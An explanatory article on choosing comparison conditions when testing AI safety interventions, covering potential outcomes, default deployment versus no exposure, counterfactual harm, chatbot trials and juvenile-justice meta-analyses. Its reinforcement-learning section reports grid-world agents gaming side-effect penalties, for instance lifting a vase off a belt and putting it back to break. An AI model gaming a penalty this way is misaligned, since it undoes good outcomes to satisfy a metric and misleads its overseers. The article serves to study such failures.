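# Choosing the Comparison When Testing an AI Safety Intervention Against Default Deployment

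## What a comparison condition is and what counts as default deployment

A comparison condition, or baseline, is what happens to the people, tasks or models that do not get an intervention. Every test of an AI safety intervention has one, even if the researchers don't state it, because a filter on a chatbot's answers, a warning to its users or more safety training can only be judged against something else. The usual choice is default deployment, which means the system, with its existing safeguards, as its developer would release it and people would use it if nobody adopted the intervention.

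Suppose a developer's released chatbot encourages crash diets in 20 of every 1,000 conversations about food. The developer adds a safeguard and the figure falls to 10. Relative to the released chatbot, the safeguard has halved the harmful behaviour. But comparing the two versions of the chatbot cannot show whether users would have eaten better with a leaflet, a friend's advice or no advice at all.

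In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians graded answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The comparison had no group of people without a chatbot, and with this measure it could not have had one, because those people would have received no answers to grade. A comparison that includes people without the system needs to measure something that can happen to them too, such as a later crisis or a visit to a doctor.

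### Three potential outcomes

Statisticians distinguish these possibilities with a notation called potential outcomes. If the outcome is one person's exam mark, Y(I) is the mark that person would get with the intervention, Y(D) is the mark under default deployment, and Y(0) is the mark with no exposure, meaning neither the intervention nor the default system. At most one of the three ever occurs. For someone who received the intervention, the counterfactual is what would have happened to that same person without it, which could be either Y(D) or Y(0). The researcher therefore needs to specify what the person would have had instead.

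The effect on one person, measured against the default, is Y(I) − Y(D). Nobody can observe it, because that would require two marks from the same person in the same exam. Researchers can estimate the average effect, however, by assigning people to groups randomly. The groups will then be alike on average in everything that preceded the assignment, including ability, motivation and past use of chatbots. The mean mark in the default group therefore estimates what the intervention group would have scored under the default, and the difference between the two group means estimates the average effect. This does not work if people choose their own group, because those who opt for the safer version may be more careful to begin with and so have a higher Y(D) than other people.

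An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If a warning raises the marks of 30 people in 100 by ten points and lowers those of another 30 by ten points, the average effect is zero. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the subgroups of interest before the trial. They should also fix the estimand in advance. The estimand is the exact quantity they mean to estimate, defined by the people, treatment, comparison and outcome.

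A field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey included all three conditions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students a chatbot that mimicked the standard ChatGPT interface and others a tutor chatbot with safeguards for learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the tutor had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, while the control group used a textbook and notes. In the exam, which all students took without a chatbot, those who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent below the control group, and those who had practised with the tutor scored about the same as the control group. A trial of the two chatbots alone would have shown that the safeguards raised scores by about a fifth, but not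 that this only brought students level with those who had used a textbook and notes.

The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of comparison. During the practice sessions, the standard chatbot raised students' results by 48 per cent over the control group, and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. By that measure, the default chatbot was beneficial. Its harm appeared only when Bastani and her colleagues looked at what students could do afterwards on their own.

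Studies of chatbots and well-being often leave out the third condition, a group that uses no AI. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point to a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no such group. Another trial, by Ibrahim and colleagues, did have one, but mainly reported the difference between a neutral chatbot and a sycophantic one, which flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Such trials can rank chatbots against each other, but they leave open whether using any of them is better for people than using none.

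### What "default deployment" can mean

The letter D in Y(D) looks precise, but people use "the default" for at least five different things.

- The raw model. Researchers often reach a model directly through its programming interface (API), without the product that a company would build around it. The model's own safety training is still there; the product's filters and other software are not. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct access with other configurations of six frontier models. When the surrounding software split a task into parts, delegated them and merged the results, measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra failure in every 14 cases. Two other kinds of software lowered it by only 0.8 points.

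- The model with its current safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the resulting improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model: 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm cases, and 52 per cent for cases of harm to others. The starting point already had several years of earlier safety work in it.

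- The previous release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) sets the version of ChatGPT's default model from 3 October 2025 beside the version from 15 August.

- A competitor's product. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, cite Microsoft's safety framework, under which the company considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download.

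- People's ordinary resources without AI. For the Turkish students these were a textbook and notes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika and the control group played Wordle and other online word games.

The second of these is normally the one to use when deciding whether to adopt a safeguard, because it is what users will get if the safeguard is not adopted. The previous release can stand in for it only while people would otherwise still use that release. Ordinary resources without AI make up the no-exposure condition, Y(0), and calling them "the default" can cause confusion. They also need their own description. For example, a control group that plays word games every day does not quite show what happens to people left to their usual habits, because the games give the group a pleasant daily task.

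OpenAI's figures for a single update suggest that the choice among these baselines matters. In conversations that involve psychosis, mania and similar conditions, clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in live traffic fell by 65 per cent compared with the August version of GPT-5. On a set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27 per cent for the August version to 92 per cent for the updated model, so failures fell by 89 per cent. The test conversations and the grading method changed along with the baseline, so the gaps between the three figures do not measure the gap between GPT-4o and the August GPT-5. A percentage reduction is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline, the conversations and the grading method.

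The no-AI condition is also getting harder to define. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run uplift studies, experiments that measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Almost all the studies the experts discussed randomised people to a language model or to a control group. The potential-outcomes reasoning behind that design assumes a stable intervention and a well-defined counterfactual. Both assumptions are harder to meet with language models, because developers change the models during a study and many people now use AI in their everyday work. In a population that already relies on chatbots, the no-AI condition that Y(0) describes may be one that hardly anyone experiences.

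### Replacing the default or adding to it

Some interventions replace the default. In October 2025, OpenAI described how it re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a different system answers the user. A clinic that swaps its chatbot for a nurse on the telephone also replaces the default. The nurse can do the job whether or not the chatbot ever existed, so the nurse's independent effect is easy to define. It is Y(I) − Y(0), the difference between how patients fare with the nurse and how they fare with neither the nurse nor the chatbot.

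Filters, warnings and further training are different because they are added to a system that stays in place, and they have no effect without it. Here Y(I) is the outcome with both the system and the safeguard, and Y(I) − Y(0) is their combined effect. The Turkish tutor, for example, gave students access to GPT-4, as the standard chatbot did, but added prompts designed to protect learning. Its users did about as well in the exam as students with textbooks. Treating this result as the effect of the prompts alone would suggest that they were useless, although they largely removed the 17 per cent loss seen with the standard chatbot.

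The independent effect of an added safeguard is its effect without the other safeguards. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 80 out of 100 harmful requests. A new filter, tested on a version of the model without that training, blocks 70 of the same requests. If the trained model already refuses 65 of those 70, adding the filter to the deployed product stops only 5 more. The filter's independent effect is then 70 requests, and its effect against the default is 5. The effect against the default is the relevant one for an upcoming release, but the independent effect becomes relevant if somebody finds a way around the training.

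Researchers can't switch off further training as they would a filter, so they have to keep a copy of the earlier model to see how the system behaves without it. The training may also have changed behaviour that nobody meant to change. The October version of GPT-5 did better than the August version on most of OpenAI's tests for disallowed content, but its rate of invented answers on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, rose from 49 to 52 per cent. That small increase is as much a part of the update's effect as the gains are.

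Developers also ship several changes together. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers about self-harm fell by 65 per cent in live traffic over a period when it rolled out both an improved model and additional safeguards. That may be a fair estimate for the whole package, but it can't be divided between the new model, the re-routing and the reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that wanted to drop one of them would not know how much of the reduction it would lose.

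### Why a before-and-after comparison is not a counterfactual

The simplest design has no control group. The developer measures the harm, introduces the safeguard and measures again. Researchers call both the first measurement and a control group a "baseline", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the first measurement cannot substitute for a control group. If the first measurement was taken last month, it gives Y(D) for last month, but the counterfactual is Y(D) for this month. In between, the school holidays may have begun, new users may have arrived, or the developer may have changed something else.

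Even if conditions stay the same, cases selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of giving a bad answer to any prompt, and a tester runs 1,000 prompts once. About 100 will get bad answers. If the tester reruns those 100 with a filter that does nothing, about 90 will get good answers, and the filter will appear to have fixed 90 per cent of the failures. Real prompts differ in difficulty, and some fail every time, so the improvement is usually smaller. Similarly, users whom a company selects for help in their worst week will, on average, have a better week afterwards with or without the help.

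Rerunning the default on the same cases and at the same time as the intervention addresses the part of the problem that comes from chance. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), an experiment on groups of language-model agents, does this. The researchers froze the agents' earlier work at 192 points and continued from each point twice with the original instructions and once with each of two added safeguards. They then compared each safeguard run with a new unchanged run rather than a stored one. The difference between the two unchanged runs from the same point also shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

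Rerunning the default model can still give a biased comparison if the test cases were chosen because that model handled them badly. OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models were handling badly, then ran the August version on them again. On mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 per cent in August to 92.6 per cent in October. On an older test, for self-harm intent, it rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent. The update was aimed at mental health, so much of the larger gain is probably real. But two models of equal quality can fail on different cases, and if a test is built from one model's failures, the other will score better even though neither is safer overall. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and does not estimate how much of the gain comes from the choice of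 cases. To find out, it would have to test both versions on conversations chosen without looking at either model's answers.

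## Deciding which question the comparison must answer

The potential outcomes Y(I), Y(D) and Y(0) allow three different comparisons, and a line of algebra connects them. Take the effect against the default, Y(I) − Y(D), and subtract Y(0) from both terms. The total stays the same:

Y(I) − Y(D) = [Y(I) − Y(0)] − [Y(D) − Y(0)]

An intervention's effect relative to the default is its effect relative to no exposure minus the default's effect relative to no exposure. An intervention can outperform the default because it helps people or because the default hurts them, and nobody can tell which from a trial of only those two conditions.

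Two invented cases show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a developer adds a warning to a dieting chatbot, and the harmful outcome is a user starting a crash diet within three months. In the second, another developer replaces a general chatbot for questions about medicines with one that answers only from approved leaflets, and the harmful outcome is a dosing error. In both cases, each user counts at most once, and a negative difference is an improvement.

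| Harmful outcomes per 1,000 users (invented) | Dieting chatbot | Medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure, Y(0) | 40 | 60 |
| Default deployment, Y(D) | 60 | 36 |
| Intervention, Y(I) | 50 | 35 |
| Effect against the default, Y(I) − Y(D) | −10 | −1 |
| Intervention against no exposure, Y(I) − Y(0) | +10 | −25 |
| Effect of the default, Y(D) − Y(0) | +20 | −24 |

The warning on the dieting chatbot removes half of the harm the chatbot causes, so harm is 10 lower than with the default but still 10 higher than with no chatbot. The restricted medicines chatbot prevents 25 dosing errors per 1,000 users compared with no chatbot, but it looks useless compared with the default because the default already prevents 24 of them.

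The choice of comparison also affects how many users a trial needs. With 1,000 users in each group, the difference between the two medicines chatbots has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 8 per 1,000, so a true difference of 1 per 1,000 could not be distinguished from chance. The comparison with no exposure has a similar standard error, but the difference to detect is 25 per 1,000.

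### Who needs which difference

A product team deciding whether to ship the warning needs Y(I) − Y(D), because it is choosing between those two versions of the chatbot.

That number is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method works in general. Y(D) measures one company's product in one month, and "one fewer dosing error per 1,000" means little to a hospital that has a worse system or none at all. Y(I) − Y(0) is more informative for such a hospital, although for an added safeguard such as the dieting warning, it measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the warning.

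A regulator will probably want Y(D) − Y(0) first, to find out whether the product already on sale is hurting people. If it is, the regulator will then want to know whether the proposed remedy brings users back to where they would have been without the product. In the dieting case it does not, and a regulator who saw only the trial of the warning could not tell.

A team with a two-group trial can borrow the missing term from another study only if Y(D) and Y(0) refer to the same people, product and outcome throughout. Two experiments on students suggest how much the effect of a default can vary. In the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues, practice with a standard chatbot lowered later exam marks by 17 per cent. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic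 and write an essay on it, and randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. On a test that everyone then took without AI, the students who had had access scored 7.2 percentage points above the others, whose average was 56.3 per cent. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Both experiments used an ordinary chatbot, but the students' ages, the subjects, the tasks and the models all differed, and any of these could explain why the effects had opposite signs.

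### Will the default continue?

If the dieting chatbot will certainly keep running whatever the team decides, the comparison with the default is the right one. The team can't achieve the rate of 40 crash dieters per 1,000 seen without a chatbot. It can only choose between 60 without the warning and 50 with it. Rejecting the warning because the result is worse than having no chatbot would leave ten more people per 1,000 on crash diets.

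The answer can change if somebody might withdraw the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot stays on the market with probability q without the warning, but stays for certain with it, because the warning satisfies the critics. Expected harm is 60q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 20q, without the warning and 50 with it, so the warning reduces expected harm only if q is above one half. At q = 0.3, adopting the warning raises expected harm from 46 to 50, even though a trial against the default would correctly show that it reduces harm by ten.

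For the medicines chatbot, the same calculation gives 36q + 60(1 − q), or 60 − 24q, which never falls below 36. The restricted version, at 35, is therefore better for every value of q. The gain is 1 per 1,000 if the general chatbot is certain to stay, and 13 per 1,000 if there is an even chance of losing it. These figures leave out the chatbots' other benefits, which users would also lose if the chatbots were withdrawn.

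The comparison with the default also misleads when the claim is that the intervention is safe. The warning cuts crash diets by a sixth, but people who use the chatbot with the warning still start crash diets a quarter more often than people with no chatbot. A company could truthfully advertise the reduction and leave most readers with the wrong idea. Criminologists face a similar problem with juvenile diversion, which keeps young offenders out of court and is usually compared with prosecution.

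### When hardly anyone lives without the technology

One objection is that no neutral condition exists for a technology already in wide use, such as ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users according to Contractor and Reyes.

The objection is right about what is normal. Contractor and Reyes told their students to study as they typically would for a college assignment, and about 70 per cent of those allowed to use AI did so. For many of these students, the AI-free condition was the unusual one. But the researchers could still create it. Proctors watched the room, and AI use in that group was close to zero.

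An AI-free group shows only how students who are used to chatbots manage without one for part of an afternoon, which may differ from how they would manage if they had never had one. Students who are out of practice at writing essays alone might do unusually badly in this group, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. A longer period without AI would give them time to readjust but would be harder to enforce.

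More importantly, the comparison needs to be specific rather than neutral. A regulator considering banning the dieting chatbot should ask what its users would do after the ban. Suppose half would stop using chatbots, with 40 crash diets per 1,000 users, and half would switch to a competitor's equally harmful chatbot, with 60 per 1,000. The overall rate would then be 50 per 1,000, the same as with the warning. "No chatbot at all" was a reasonable choice of Y(0) for measuring the product's effect on people, but it is a poor prediction of what would happen under a ban.

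Contractor and Reyes make a related distinction in research on learning, between trials that compare AI with what students would ordinarily do and trials that compare it with an active alternative such as human tutoring or note-taking. Trials of the second kind estimate the value of AI relative to that alternative, so they don't measure whether AI helps students learn.

### Harm relative to a default action

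Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the choice of baseline into the definition of harm. An action harms a person, on their account, to the extent that the person would have been better off under a specified default action. Let a be the action taken, ā the default action, x the circumstances and y what actually happened. U is a utility function, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. If y* is what would have happened under the default, the harm is the average, over the possible values of y*, of

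max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The "max" means that a person who would have been worse off under the default adds nothing to the harm. That case counts toward the benefit, a separate quantity with the same formula but the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the action's expected utility minus the default's equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under either treatment 80 patients in 100 survive, so the two would look equally good in a trial. But Treatment 1 saves 30 people who would have died and kills nobody, whereas Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. They report that doctors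 systematically prefer Treatment 1.

We cannot work out this split from outcome rates, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Calculating it requires a causal model of how the treatment works, although Richens and colleagues describe how to find an upper limit on the harm without one. The dieting chatbot's rates of 60 and 50 could result from a warning that spares ten users and harms nobody, or from one that spares all 60 but drives 50 other people to crash diets, perhaps by mentioning methods they had never heard of.

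If the default is instead no exposure, we can conclude from the same data that the chatbot with its warning harms at least 10 users per 1,000. With the warning in place, 50 users per 1,000 come to harm, and at most 40 of them would have come to harm without the chatbot. Relative to the version without the warning, the chatbot with its warning may still harm nobody.

Under this definition, the default action can never do harm, because what happened and what would have happened are the same. If an evaluator takes the released chatbot as the default, a company that keeps running it unchanged scores zero for harm, whatever it does to its users. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* discusses a medical equivalent, in which a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, gives Treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The doctor did no harm if the default is following the guidelines,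 but the treatment did harm if the default is no treatment. The appendix recommends no treatment as the default, because the question is what the treatment itself does. For a doctor who neglects to give a treatment that the guidelines require, it recommends the required treatment as the default. It offers no general rule for choosing, and argues that no single default could suit every case.

The appendix also has an example that bears on the ban discussed above. Bob has two dollars. Alice steals one, knowing that a more efficient thief, Eve, was about to take both and will now give up. Counting everything that follows from the theft, Alice leaves Bob a dollar better off. If we hold Eve's behaviour fixed, Alice costs him a dollar, which matches most people's view that she has harmed him. A developer who says that its users would otherwise go to a worse chatbot is using the first calculation.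 That may be relevant to whether a ban would help, but it does not show that the chatbot is harmless.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action does harm if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. This is closer to how a regulator with a fixed standard works. If the standard were 45 crash diets per 1,000 users, the dieting chatbot would fail with or without the warning. This approach still requires choosing a baseline, however. In one of the paper's examples, whether Veronica's rescue harms Betty depends on which default utility one chooses.

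### Why deployers may reject something that works

The split between harm and benefit also helps explain some decisions that look irrational when judged by averages. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) defines a "counterfactual miss" as a bad decision that would not have occurred without the AI, and a "counterfactual hit" as a good decision that would not have occurred without it.

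Lehner and Yeo give the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its taxis were at fault in 94 per cent fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Lehner and Yeo argue that a human driver would not have made that mistake. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and about a year later General Motors gave up on robotaxis. Some people may dispute Cruise's own comparison, but Lehner and Yeo observe that overall safety rates do not seem to have played much part in the decision.

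They also work through an illustration about radiologists who use AI to look for cancer. Under their probabilities, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Radiologists working alone miss 55 of these cancers, and radiologists with AI miss 40. The AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found, a net reduction of 15 misses. A missed cancer usually leads to a review of the case, so Lehner and Yeo assume that the hospital discovers 80 per cent of the new misses. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis, so they assume that it discovers only 1 per cent of the new finds. The hospital will therefore learn of about eight of the cancers missed because of the AI and probably none of those found because of it.

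When Lehner and Yeo include the harm these discoveries do to the hospital, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, the hospital ends up worse off. The value of the diagnoses rises from 0.18 to 0.40 per case on their scale, but the hospital's expected utility falls to about 0.15. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on their large penalty for a discovered miss. Still, the mechanism seems plausible, and hindsight could make the problem worse, since an expert reviewer who already knows where the tumour is may feel sure that she would have spotted it.

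The same problem can arise when one safeguard replaces another. Lehner and Yeo consider an algorithm for predicting reoffending that replaces COMPAS, a widely used older one. If the new algorithm recommends parole for someone who then commits a serious crime, journalists can check what COMPAS would have recommended. If it recommends against parole for someone who would have been released under COMPAS, that person stays in prison and nobody sees the crime that was prevented. All the news about the new algorithm could therefore be bad even if it is more accurate. Lehner and Yeo suggest showing judges and parole boards both algorithms' recommendations, so that the older one's mistakes are visible too.

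### Starting state, inaction from the start, inaction from now

AI researchers also have to choose baselines in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent rewarded for crossing a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, so that the agent receives r − β·d(s; s′), where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the actual state of the world, s, and a baseline state, s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three choices of s′ in small simulated grid worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

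The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world when the agent began. In one of the grid worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. With two of the three distance measures tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state. This baseline penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause and rewards it for preventing them.

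Inaction from the start compares the world with how it would now be if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so under several versions of the penalty the agent lifted it off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. When the baseline contains a harm, preventing that harm counts as a disturbance, and the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing the good it has done. Similarly, if a developer graded safeguards by how little they change a chatbot's answers, and the original answers were harmful, a safeguard that left them alone would get the best score.

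Inaction from now, which the researchers call stepwise inaction, compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent has no reason to put the vase back, because it is penalized only once for each change, at the time of the change. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the comparison shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by predicting the later consequences of each action and penalizing them when the agent acts.

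Even that leaves a gap, which Krakovna described two years later in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020). In the example, an agent accelerates a car toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It receives the predicted penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. From then on, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision adds no further penalty and braking would probably incur one. A baseline of inaction from the start would give the agent a reason to stop.

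These baselines correspond closely to the comparisons available for a deployed product. The starting state is a measurement taken before launch, inaction from the start is no exposure, and inaction from now is default deployment. Suppose, in the dieting example, that 35 people per 1,000 were starting crash diets before the chatbot's launch, and that a fashion for fasting would have raised this to 40 without the chatbot. With the chatbot and the warning, the rate is 50. This is 15 higher than in the starting state, with 5 of the increase due to the fashion. It is 10 higher than under inaction from the start, but 10 lower than under inaction from now.

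After a launch that raises the rate from 40 to 60, a developer that always compares its next version with its current one could lower the rate to 55, then 50, then 45, and report an improvement each time. Only a comparison with the rate before the launch would include the original rise.

In the discussion below the 2020 post, a reader asked whether the penalty should depend on whether the baseline is good or bad. Vika replied that a baseline describes the default course of events, whether or not anyone would want it, and is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. This works well for separating causes, but when the default is terrible, an agent can do a lot of harm without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a winding road, where a driver who does nothing will crash, so an agent that spills coffee all over the car incurs no penalty for the spill. They suggest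 using "following the road" as the baseline instead, but admit that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a version with the protections that a careful developer would normally include. Someone would have to decide what those protections are and then build that version, since it may differ from both the product on sale and having no chatbot at all.

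## When the default does harm: evidence from criminal justice

In juvenile diversion, a police officer may let a teenager go with a warning or refer the family to counselling or another service instead of bringing charges. Criminologists have run randomised experiments on diversion since the 1960s, mostly in the United States. Most of these experiments compared diversion with the usual procedure, in which the case goes to court.

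Court is itself an intervention, and it could reduce or increase reoffending. It may deter the teenager or put the family in touch with help. But it may label the teenager as a delinquent, so that police and teachers treat him differently, or bring him into contact with more serious offenders. If court makes teenagers more likely to reoffend, a diversion programme will look good by comparison even if its counselling achieves nothing. In the notation of the earlier sections, Y(D) is the outcome after court, Y(0) the outcome after simple release, and Y(I) the outcome after diversion with services.

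### Treating court as the intervention

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, reversed the comparison in these experiments by treating court as the intervention and diversion or release as the comparison. They asked whether court reduces later offending. Their review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy research, pooled 29 experiments with 7,304 juveniles, reported between 1973 and 2008. Every experiment assigned juveniles to court or an alternative before any court had ruled on the current offence, either at random or nearly so (by taking every other case, for example). Where an experiment had several alternatives, the reviewers used the least intrusive one, because release makes the strongest contrast with court.

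The experiments measured crime in different ways, so each result was converted to a standardised mean difference, d, before they were combined. d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of outcomes within a group. A negative d means more crime after court.

Twenty-seven experiments reported how many juveniles offended again. At the first follow-up, on average 10 to 11 months later, d was −0.11. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.24 to 0.02, so chance could explain the result. At the longest follow-up, d was −0.15 and the interval (−0.27 to −0.04) excluded zero. In a summary for the US Department of Justice with the same title, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013) describe the −0.11 as an increase in delinquency of about 5 to 6 per cent. With an effect of that size,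 if half of the diverted juveniles reoffended, about 55 per cent of those sent to court would too.

These figures come from official records, so the juveniles who had been to court may have been caught more often only because police watched them more closely. Five experiments also asked the juveniles about their offending. The result was again negative, at −0.15, and Petrosino and colleagues take it as a sign that the court group did commit more crime. The support is weak because the interval, −0.40 to 0.10, includes zero.

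Two of the experiments had serious problems. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, more than half of the youths assigned to diversion refused it and went to court. In the other experiment, many youths dropped out because the researchers randomised them before they and their parents had agreed to take part. Without these two experiments, the effect at first follow-up was −0.14 and the interval excluded zero.

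The effect of court also seems to have depended on the juveniles' prior records. In the experiments where more than two-thirds of the juveniles had a prior record, d was −0.29. In the three experiments restricted to first-time offenders, it was +0.31, which would mean that court reduced crime, although the interval (−0.11 to 0.73) included zero. Three experiments are too few to establish that court helps first-time offenders, but the overall average may combine opposite effects.

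The average therefore gives moderate evidence that court did some harm and no evidence that it prevented crime. Petrosino and colleagues point out that court is more expensive than release, so release would be favoured even if court had no effect on crime. Likewise, a safeguard that performs no better than the default can be worth adopting if it is cheaper or less intrusive.

### What the services themselves add

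In the 14 experiments that compared court with simple release, d was −0.04 (interval −0.17 to 0.07), where a negative value means court did worse. In the 13 that compared court with diversion and services, such as family counselling, d was −0.16 (interval −0.39 to 0.06). If court had the same effect in both sets of experiments, diversion with services was better than simple release by the difference, 0.12. Three-quarters of the apparent benefit of diversion with services would then have come from the services and a quarter from staying out of court.

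The data are not precise enough for this subtraction. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the interval around the 0.12 at about −0.13 to 0.37, so the services may have helped a good deal, done nothing or done slight harm. The 2013 summary by Petrosino and colleagues also gives the two contrasts for the number of offences and for their seriousness. The last column here shows one contrast subtracted from the other; a positive number means services did better than release.

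| Outcome at first follow-up | Court against release, d | Court against diversion with services, d | Implied effect of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | −0.04 (14 studies) | −0.16 (13 studies) | +0.12 |
| Number of offences | −0.36 (3 studies) | −0.18 (4 studies) | −0.18 |
| Seriousness of offences | +0.02 (6 studies) | −0.33 (3 studies) | +0.35 |

Services look worse than doing nothing when measured by the number of offences, but much better when measured by the seriousness of those offences. Some of the cells contain only three or four studies, so this difference could easily be noise, and it would be unwise to base a theory of counselling on it.

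The two sets of experiments differed in more than the alternative they offered. Researchers at Michigan State University ran 12 of the 29, many of them on a programme their team had developed, in which volunteers or staff advocated for the child and drew up agreements about behaviour. Those 12 had an average d of −0.20, against −0.03 for the other 15 with usable data. The Michigan programme may have been better or the local courts worse, and we can't tell which by subtracting averages across different places.

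It is better to put all three conditions in the same experiment. Any harm done by court then affects both comparisons equally and cancels out. A later Campbell review, *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior* (Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere, 2018), found eight studies of this kind. It covered only diversion by the police before any charge.

The full review by Wilson and colleagues drew 31 comparisons from 19 evaluations, 13 of them randomised. The odds of reoffending (the number who reoffend divided by the number who do not) were 0.77 times as high for diverted youths as for those who went through the courts. Wilson and colleagues translate this as 44 per cent reoffending after diversion, assuming that 50 per cent do so after court. If only 20 per cent reoffended after court, the same odds ratio would give about 16 per cent after diversion, a difference of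 four points instead of six.

Across all the studies, the odds ratio for reoffending compared with court was 0.67 for diversion without services and 0.82 for diversion with services. If 50 per cent reoffend after court, the reoffending rates would be 40 and 45 per cent respectively. Services therefore appear to make diversion less effective, the opposite of what the earlier review found. But in the eight studies that tested both against the same court condition, diversion with services did slightly better. If services had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the evidence gives no basis for saying that either kind of diversion works better.

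This comparison deserves more weight than the subtraction across separate studies because it holds the court condition fixed. It suggests that much of the benefit of police diversion comes from keeping teenagers out of court, and that counselling has not yet been shown to have an effect of its own, though a modest one remains possible. A trial showing that counselling is better than prosecution would be little help to a city that already releases most of its minor offenders and is deciding whether to pay for counselling.

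We also don't know exactly what going to court involved. The original researchers were interested in their diversion programmes, and many described the comparison condition only as "official processing" or "traditional processing". Petrosino and colleagues could not tell how many of the cases the courts eventually dismissed. If the courts dismissed most of them, going to court may have meant a few anxious weeks followed by release, and the small gap of 0.04 between court and release would be unsurprising. In that case, we could learn little from the experiments about a court that regularly imposes probation or detention.

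### Prison against milder sentences

Researchers usually compare prison with another punishment. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 981 estimates from 116 studies, covering about 4.5 million offenders in 15 countries. Each study compared people sentenced to custody, such as prison, jail or juvenile detention, with people given a non-custodial sentence. The alternative was probation for 54 per cent of the estimates and intensive probation for another 15 per cent.

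The average correlation between a custodial sentence and later reoffending was 0.079, with an interval from 0.061 to 0.096. Petrich and colleagues explain that a correlation of about 0.08 corresponds to a gap of 8 percentage points. If 46 per cent of the non-custodial group reoffended, 54 per cent of the custodial group would. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, says in its summary of the research that an estimated 54 per cent of people given custody reoffended, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The summary leaves out the assumption behind these figures, so a reader could easily mistake them for observed rates, when only the gap between them comes from the studies.

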